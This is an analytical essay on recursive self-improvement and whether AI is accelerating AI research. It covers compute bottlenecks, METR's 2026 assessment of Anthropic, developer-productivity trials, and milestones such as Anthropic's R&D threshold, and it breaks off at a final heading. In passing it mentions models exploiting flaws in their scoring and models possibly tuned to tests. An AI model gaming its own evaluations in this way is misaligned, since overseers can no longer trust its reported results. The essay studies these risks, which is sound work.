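A study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. The research group Epoch AI used that figure to argue that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Nobody knows whether labour and capital are as hard to substitute in AI research as in manufacturing. Even if research could speed up at most sixfold, that would allow several years' worth of software progress in the first year after automation, before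 ideas became much harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so they looked at how far the companies shifted their spending from people to chips. When they counted all research compute as the input, their estimate was 2.58, which means AI labour could largely replace compute. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

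Both results come from the same 27 yearly observations, in which companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. A unit of computing got cheaper, so if compute is the input, companies were switching to something cheaper. But models grew so much that an experiment near the size of the largest ones became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. Companies were therefore paying more for something they couldn't do without, if the input is experiments.

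The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, which also fixed the number of near-frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took about 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the second estimate if it were constant, but could badly distort it if the true ratio changed over the decade. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. Whitfill has also suggested that σ might fall as research changes, in which case an explosion could start and then fizzle out.

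### Doing more with the same chips

Tom Davidson answers the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that researchers need compute to run experiments, and that better software reduces how much compute each experiment needs. If doubling the level of software lets a laboratory run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, *C* in effect rises in step with *A*, and the doublings get shorter again. Smaller savings could be enough. In the example with α = 0.5, progress accelerates if each doubling of software makes the laboratory's experiment compute more than about 52% more productive. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on LessWrong, makes the similar point that σ describes how labour and compute combine at one moment, and does not determine how much more productive better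 software will make both of them over time.

This reply fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful. As software improves, a company trains more capable models, and an experiment close to their size still takes the same fraction of its chips. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. He sees no sign that this slowed algorithmic progress.

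A commenter on the forum version of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made a related argument from history. Compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were low, the shortage of labour should have nearly halted progress by now. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple model, but a weaker one to a model in which near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

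Better researchers would also waste less compute. They could catch bugs before a run starts, choose more informative tests and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. Estimates of σ from other industries cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer, so they may understate what AI could do with fixed compute. But once a laboratory had eliminated the waste, compute would again limit its progress, though at a higher speed.

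Davidson concludes that σ in AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, largely because he finds the ceilings implied by lower values too low to be believable. In that range, limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop the later ones. He estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite this bottleneck, software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

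### Learning from small models

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Forethought cites as evidence that they can OpenAI's prediction of some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI already had a design and wanted to know how it would perform at a larger size. Small experiments may be much less useful for finding a new design whose advantages appear only at that size.

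Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable advances have depended on large amounts of compute. His team added three improvements known to help at any size to a model of 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. The Transformer design, by contrast, brought gains of 10 to 50 times, but only with far more compute. Researchers introduced multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models. Its benefits became obvious only when models grew so large that memory ran short. Josephson adds that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips, so the success of such experiments doesn't show that researchers could manage with very little compute.

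*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of past progress, found a similar pattern. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to two changes whose value grows with the amount of compute. These were the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

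The experiments give some support to Davidson. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that an LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The largest Transformer in these tests had only about 29 million parameters, so small models can reveal an advantage that grows with size, provided researchers test several sizes and know what to compare. But small models can also mislead researchers. The other change replaced an earlier rule for balancing size and text, which was mistaken partly because it was based on models that were too small.

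A company may also be able to predict a gain without being able to use it. An algorithm that pays off only in enormous training runs is of little help to a company that can't afford a larger run. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing to capability until training compute catches up. But they also suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to ever larger computers because they had reason to look for them. With a fixed number of chips, companies might look for other kinds and find them, though nobody has tested this.

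### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to building their successors. But he expects so much wasted effort that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

His first reason is that AI is best at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many changes work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished assistant, is in getting the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs, but it never changed his job.

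Lambert also doubts that a company could make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem before long, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. In the growth model, this means a low λ. If λ were 0.5, a thousand times as many agents would make research only about 32 times as fast, even with plenty of compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation also overstates the gains by implying that unlimited researchers could finish everything at once. Real experiments take time, and some cannot begin until others have ended.

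The last source of loss is office politics. People will still decide which projects get chips, and Lambert doubts they would hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems working alone. He considers this a small but permanent drag on progress.

Lambert draws on experience more than measurement, and some of his losses would shrink as AI improved. For example, people have trouble thinking of 300 tasks a day, but AI might get better at it. Progress also wouldn't need to be very efficient to matter. A reader of Interconnects, responding to an earlier post by Lambert, guessed that people without AI help would need perhaps five years to get from superhuman AI programmers to AI that can automate all of AI research. If so, research going only five times as fast would take about a year.

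Office workers could still lose their jobs if Lambert's forecast is right. He thinks that progress without a fast takeoff could produce AI that can replace most remote workers. Steady progress can reach the level a particular job requires, as accelerating progress can.

### Results that are hard to check

Since self-improvement depends on quick checks, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute more to making models cheaper to run than to designing new architectures, which cost much more to test. Automatic tests can also be misleading. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark, even though the changes had passed its tests. A model trained only to pass such tests would not learn what the maintainers cared about.

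The problem gets worse when AI creates its own training tasks or grades its own work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) list the difficulties, including models that exploit flaws in their scoring and uncertainty about how far to trust a model's judgement of itself. They argue that researchers working with AI would find the next major ideas sooner than AI alone would. Theirs is a position paper and includes no experiment comparing the two.

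Data could be another bottleneck, because much of the progress that developers credit to better algorithms may come from better data. AI might need millions of examples of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought examined this and similar objections, and doubts that a lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

Research judgement is the hardest skill to score. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay, argues that current AI is very good at developing existing approaches but may not be able to invent new ones. It adds that when AI does 95% of a process, the other 5% can still limit the overall speed. By the simple formula in the previous section, research could then go no faster than 20 times its old speed.

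The limit could be much higher if researchers can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks. With that value, research input could rise about 2,200-fold if AI supplied unlimited labour for 95% of the tasks and all the human researchers moved to the remaining 5%. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks.

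To estimate how quickly this is happening, the paper gives each kind of progress a return, which must be above 1 for an explosion. The return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for AI's ability to do more tasks and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip. An explosion occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

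These results suggest that tasks AI cannot yet do are not the main obstacle. But the paper measures growth in what AI can do by the length of the software and research tasks it can complete half the time, and these tasks usually have a clear score. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its performance on these tasks, the first estimate is too high. The simulations also leave out the compute needed for experiments, and including it could make an explosion less likely.

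### Chips, energy and training time

More chips would ease several of these constraints, but new data centres and power supplies take a long time to build, and local opposition can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Buying chips early is also financially risky. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining why he could not commit to $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027. Part of him wondered whether tenfold growth would continue, but if the growth came a year late, or was fivefold instead of tenfold, the company could go bankrupt. So hardware limits the speed of research at any given time, and that limit rises only as fast as companies can finance and build more hardware.

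Training time delays self-improvement. A leading model can take months to train, and the AI systems doing the research can't benefit from many design improvements until the new model is ready. But better software also shortens training, because it reduces the computing needed to train an equally capable model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration but not prevent it. Companies could also improve a model between full training runs by giving it better tools or a shorter round of extra training.

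In Forethought's simulations, an intelligence explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion takes more than ten months with a 100-day run and more than seven months with a 30-day run. These results make an overnight explosion very unlikely, but an explosion close to these minimums would still give people outside the laboratory less than a year to prepare.

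## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is held by the companies that do the research. Anthropic let an outside evaluation group, METR, examine its evidence from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The METR team, whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, worked inside the company, where it interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR published its findings that November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

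METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear criteria for success. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The METR team was also not unanimous (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

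Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one year. This was hardly a jump, since it counts as a discontinuity of only one year on AI Impacts' measure. But if the doubled pace lasts, progress that would have taken another ten years will take five.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of which models to include.

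The result also depends on the index's assumptions about test difficulty. If one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and the next answers 80%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the extra questions are, which can't be worked out from the percentages alone. When METR tried other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

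Fithian (2026) found the same kind of problem in METR's best-known benchmark, as reported in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An AI system's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. AI that improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up as its time horizon rose from 2 minutes to 30, and to slow down afterwards.

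Anthropic's progress may also have jumped once and then returned to its old pace, rather than sped up lastingly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggested that Mythos Preview might have been a bigger model, trained with more compute than the trend would predict. In that case, progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. The analysis also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal tests, which would inflate their scores.

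METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and these stayed above the old trend. Adding the newest scores raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Both findings make a lasting change more likely than a single step, though a year is a short time to tell the two apart.

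When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's early models may have scored below their actual ability, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the lower figure is the misleading one. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so its later progress looks fast by comparison.

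### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR relied more on evidence that readers cannot see than on the index. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is believable, since a list of what works would be valuable to a competitor, but the removals mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

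There are some grounds for trusting METR's conclusions. METR kept control of them and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR reported that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead to METR losing access in the future. It also disclosed that it never tried the unreleased models and worked entirely from records and interviews.

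The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private statements had already differed in emphasis. In its public report in August, the company said AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the models of mid-July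 had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for many reasons, such as hiring better people, buying more chips or finding a good idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it tested. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That advance in method could have happened without AI doing the research.

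METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if the company's pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

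One researcher said in an interview that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so people left some experiments undone. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". So in October 2026 the speedup came mostly from AI helping people do research, and the closed loop described in the growth models had not begun.

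*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. That would count against Lambert's forecast that waste will keep progress close to linear. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside readers can't tell whether METR examined the ones Lambert has in mind.

### Cotra's step from twofold to tenfold

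Ajeya Cotra gives a much larger number in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Researchers improve only the software, but a model's capability also depends on the compute used to train it, which has kept growing at its old rate. Suppose software and compute each used to add 5 points of progress a year, for a total of 10. To double the total to 20 while compute still adds 5, software has to add 15, three times as much as before. If software had supplied two thirds of the old progress, it would have to add 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then lowers the bottom to 2 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are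 both uncertain.

Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally (α = 0.5 in the growth model), so labour has to rise by the square of the desired speedup. For software progress to be two to three times as fast, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.

Finally, a laboratory that moves faster uses up its easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring people and buying compute at a steady rate. The number of people still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger uplift to hold the new pace. Anthropic has been moving faster for months, so Cotra puts the labour uplift needed today at "maybe" ten, but says it could be substantially more or less.

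The table shows the labour uplift needed to make software progress two to three times as fast for different weightings of labour and compute, not only equal ones. The figures do not account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption about labour and experiment compute | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Labour counts for 70% | 3 to 5 times |
| Labour counts for 50% (Cotra) | 4 to 9 times |
| Labour counts for 41%, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests | 5 to 15 times |
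| Labour counts for a third | 8 to 27 times |
| Equal weights, harder to substitute (σ = 0.71) | 5 to 22 times |
| Equal weights, much harder to substitute (σ = 0.5) | impossible |

At σ = 0.5, extra labour can at most double the speed of research, so a confirmed threefold speedup from labour alone would rule that value out.

All these figures assume that AI helps only by adding labour. If AI also lets a laboratory learn more from each experiment, as Davidson expects, a smaller uplift would produce the same acceleration.

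The allowance for harder ideas is the weakest part of the calculation. If software had been tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and each doubling makes further improvement twice as hard, then speeding up software progress 2.5 times requires an uplift of about 6 at the start, 14 after three months and 32 after six months. Cotra's estimate of ten is at the low end of this range, so either AI began speeding up research noticeably only recently, or ideas are getting harder more slowly than assumed here, or the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

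A tenfold uplift means more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra compares it to putting researchers in a bubble where they live through ten days for every day outside. Ten people cannot do in a day what one person can do in ten, because they have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others are finished. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people.

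Cotra also writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, a huge gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, which is a reason for caution. Under Cotra's first two assumptions, quadrupling the old pace would require an uplift of about 30 to 49, again before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Progress can still compound if each new model raises the uplift enough, but this is the part of the feedback loop that researchers understand least.

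### What more code says about research

If Cotra is right, the people at Anthropic should be getting much more done. The company's figures on code support this, since the amount of code an engineer adds each day rose eightfold after barely changing for four years. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of its new code, which is probably an underestimate because the rest includes code that other software generates automatically. The eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

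Thomas Kwa, also at METR, concludes from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work combine by multiplication, eight times the code means 2.8 times the research. If coding took a third of the time, it means twice the research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

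One objection is that the amount of code can rise much faster than the number of useful results, because when code is easier to write, people write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. A reader of Kwa's post described being able to test more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Another reader pointed out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half the time, even instant coding could at most double the total amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers now use far more code for each result, or that much of the code is wasted.

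The value of AI's work can be hard to state as years of human work saved. In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But no company would have assigned someone to the task for that long. Anthropic would have gone without the fixes, so they were useful but did not save it four years of work.

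Anthropic reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude decided which sessions counted as successes, and the mix of tasks changed from month to month. Claude was also the judge for the 64% result on research choices, which covered only moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

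### Why people misjudge their own speed

The most direct method is to ask researchers how much faster they work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, who were using Mythos Preview, the median answer was a fourfold gain. By October, informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji, gave an average of about 12 times for the most capable internal model. Cotra notes that this closely matches the calculated tenfold uplift. The match could easily be a coincidence, since both numbers are rough, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

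Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold uplift, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, at meetings and thinking as well as coding. It describes this as very unlikely. Anthropic itself expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower than four, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

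The results of such surveys depend heavily on their wording. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked participants separately about speed and value. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. This gap may arise because people use AI most on tasks that matter least, or because they finish a draft quickly and then wait for someone else. The same participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other participants.

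Small surveys can also miss what they are meant to detect. Anthropic used one to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the claim and agreed with it, but thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents and too few answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no. METR further objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI could speed up research a great deal before then.

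The best reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

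In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant explained how they lost time. They lost some because they did not notice that the AI had finished. They lost more by repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of the project's style, which better instructions to the AI could have prevented. Such problems are weak evidence of how much AI could help someone who had learned to use it.

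The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, before agents could work unaided for hours. METR repeated the experiment later that year and included the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks from the experiment for which they wanted it, so the results probably missed the cases where AI helped most. METR thought the true speedup was likely larger.

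The old trial is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps in late 2026, but it still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. Someone who reports a twelvefold speedup could be greatly overestimating it and still be working much faster than before.

### Work that no test can score

Benchmarks avoid self-deception, but they mostly contain tasks that a computer can check, so scores may rise faster than ability at research as a whole. Two weeks after its Anthropic assessment, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and less clearly defined tasks.

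Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI, as METR itself does, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But progress remained exponential on tasks with a checkable answer.

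Designing a good evaluation is reasonably representative of research, because it requires someone to decide what is worth measuring and to foresee how the measurement could go wrong. The failure suggests that people still had to do an important part of the work in November 2026. This is consistent with the doubling at Anthropic, which concerned well-specified tasks, but it means that the company may be getting better much faster at some parts of research than at others. Under Amdahl's law, the parts that improve more slowly will limit the overall speedup.

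### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

In October 2026, while METR was still at Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It also reported that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

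Anthropic and Google had both handed most of their programming to AI, but only Anthropic appeared to be speeding up. They used different indexes and comparison periods, which may account for part of the difference. Anthropic may also have found better ways of using AI in research. Google's experience shows that a company can automate most of its code without its models improving any faster, as one would expect if experiments or judgement were limiting its progress.

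A lasting difference in pace between the two would also matter outside AI research. If Anthropic progressed twice as fast as an otherwise equal rival, its lead would grow each year by as much as the rival progressed in that year. Hanson's UberTool would need a similar but much larger lead before it could take over other firms' markets.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term in its broad sense.

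The two statements can both be true. The October finding was about whether overall progress had sped up, and AI could be contributing even if the pace was steady. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to maintain the same pace, and AI may be supplying it. Google would then depend heavily on AI without progressing any faster than before. Things may also have changed between the two statements, or the executive's claims in an interview about new products may have been less guarded than those in the safety report. Deciding between these explanations would take the kind of internal data that METR saw at Anthropic.

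## Which milestones would signal a discontinuity

Even METR's staff, who spent weeks inside Anthropic, did not fully agree on how fast its research was moving. Forecasters and companies have therefore proposed milestones to show how far self-improvement has gone. Of the five main ones, four describe what AI can do, and the fifth, from Anthropic's safety policy, describes how fast AI is progressing.

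### Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts with a milestone it calls Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep it and let its human software engineers go. In practice a company can keep both, so the milestone could pass without a noticeable event. It also covers only coding, so people might still decide which experiments to run.

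The group first tried to predict when the milestone would arrive from the length of tasks that AI can complete. But nobody knows what length would be enough to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite length would be enough. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, lowered his requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

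By August the group preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The group puts Automated Coder at an uplift of about 20. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the forecast subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August and a doubling time of five months. The remainder would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

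The result depends heavily on the starting point. If the uplift was already fourfold in August, as Anthropic's staff had estimated in the spring, the same calculation gives September 2027. With the twelvefold uplift from the October staff polls, which METR considered very loose evidence, it gives early 2027.

### Superhuman AI Researcher

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the next milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, in a similar way. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. It also requires skills that Automated Coder leaves out, such as choosing which ideas to test.

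The comparison is between whole workforces, so a very large number of fast AI researchers could outperform the human staff even if none of them matched the best person. Reaching the milestone would not make human researchers useless, because a company might still do better with both than with AI alone. A direct test would give people without AI and AI without people the same computing power for several months, then compare the results. A company in a close race is unlikely to take AI away from its best researchers for that long.

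Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, a much cheaper test that Anthropic uses. A model is given problems that the company's staff have already solved and has to find the root cause of each. Claude Mythos Preview found 54.8% of the causes, and an unreleased model called Model 2 found 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Someone had already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving, so a model could reach 85% and still be poor at choosing what to work on.

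### AI that beats top experts

The most demanding of the three AI Futures Project milestones is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By November the group was also describing it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

TED-AI matters most for employment, because the other two milestones concern the work of a few thousand people at AI companies. It is also the hardest to verify, because testers would have to compare AI with leading experts in many fields, including fields where experts disagree about what good work looks like. And "can automate" describes only an ability, not what the AI would cost to run or whether anyone had built a product around it.

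### An AI that builds its successor

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark prefers a milestone that does not compare AI with people. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) asks when an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. This milestone is the easiest to picture as an event, in which engineers would give an AI system a data centre, let it work alone and test whatever it produced.

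The word "successor" sets no minimum improvement, though, so an AI that followed its makers' recipe and produced a slightly better version of itself would qualify. Clark expects the first demonstration within a year or two, probably with a model well behind the best, because leading models cost far more to train. Such a demonstration would close the loop, but research might still go faster with people involved. In the growth models, even a closed loop accelerates only if the returns to research are high enough.

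The benchmark PostTrainBench already tests part of recursive self-improvement on a small scale. It gives an AI agent a small language model to train for a higher score on a particular test. By April 2026, the best agents' models scored 25–28%, while versions trained by professional teams scored 51%. An agent that beat those teams would show that it can improve a finished design, which is easier than inventing the next one.

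A company could therefore reach this milestone before or after Superhuman AI Researcher. It would come first if an AI could build a mediocre successor alone while human researchers could still do better, and later if an AI outperformed the best researchers but still needed people for a few steps.

### Progress doubled by AI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company plans to have as its models become more capable. One of its thresholds concerns AI research. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

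1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The February 2026 version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities as a whole. Cotra estimates that researchers must work about ten times as fast to double overall progress, so a company would pass a threshold of doubled productivity much earlier.

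By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security projects, to be keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, and to have a team that is better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programme. But the threshold measures only the speed of progress, so a laboratory could meet it while people still direct all the research and its models cannot do any office job unaided.

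### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

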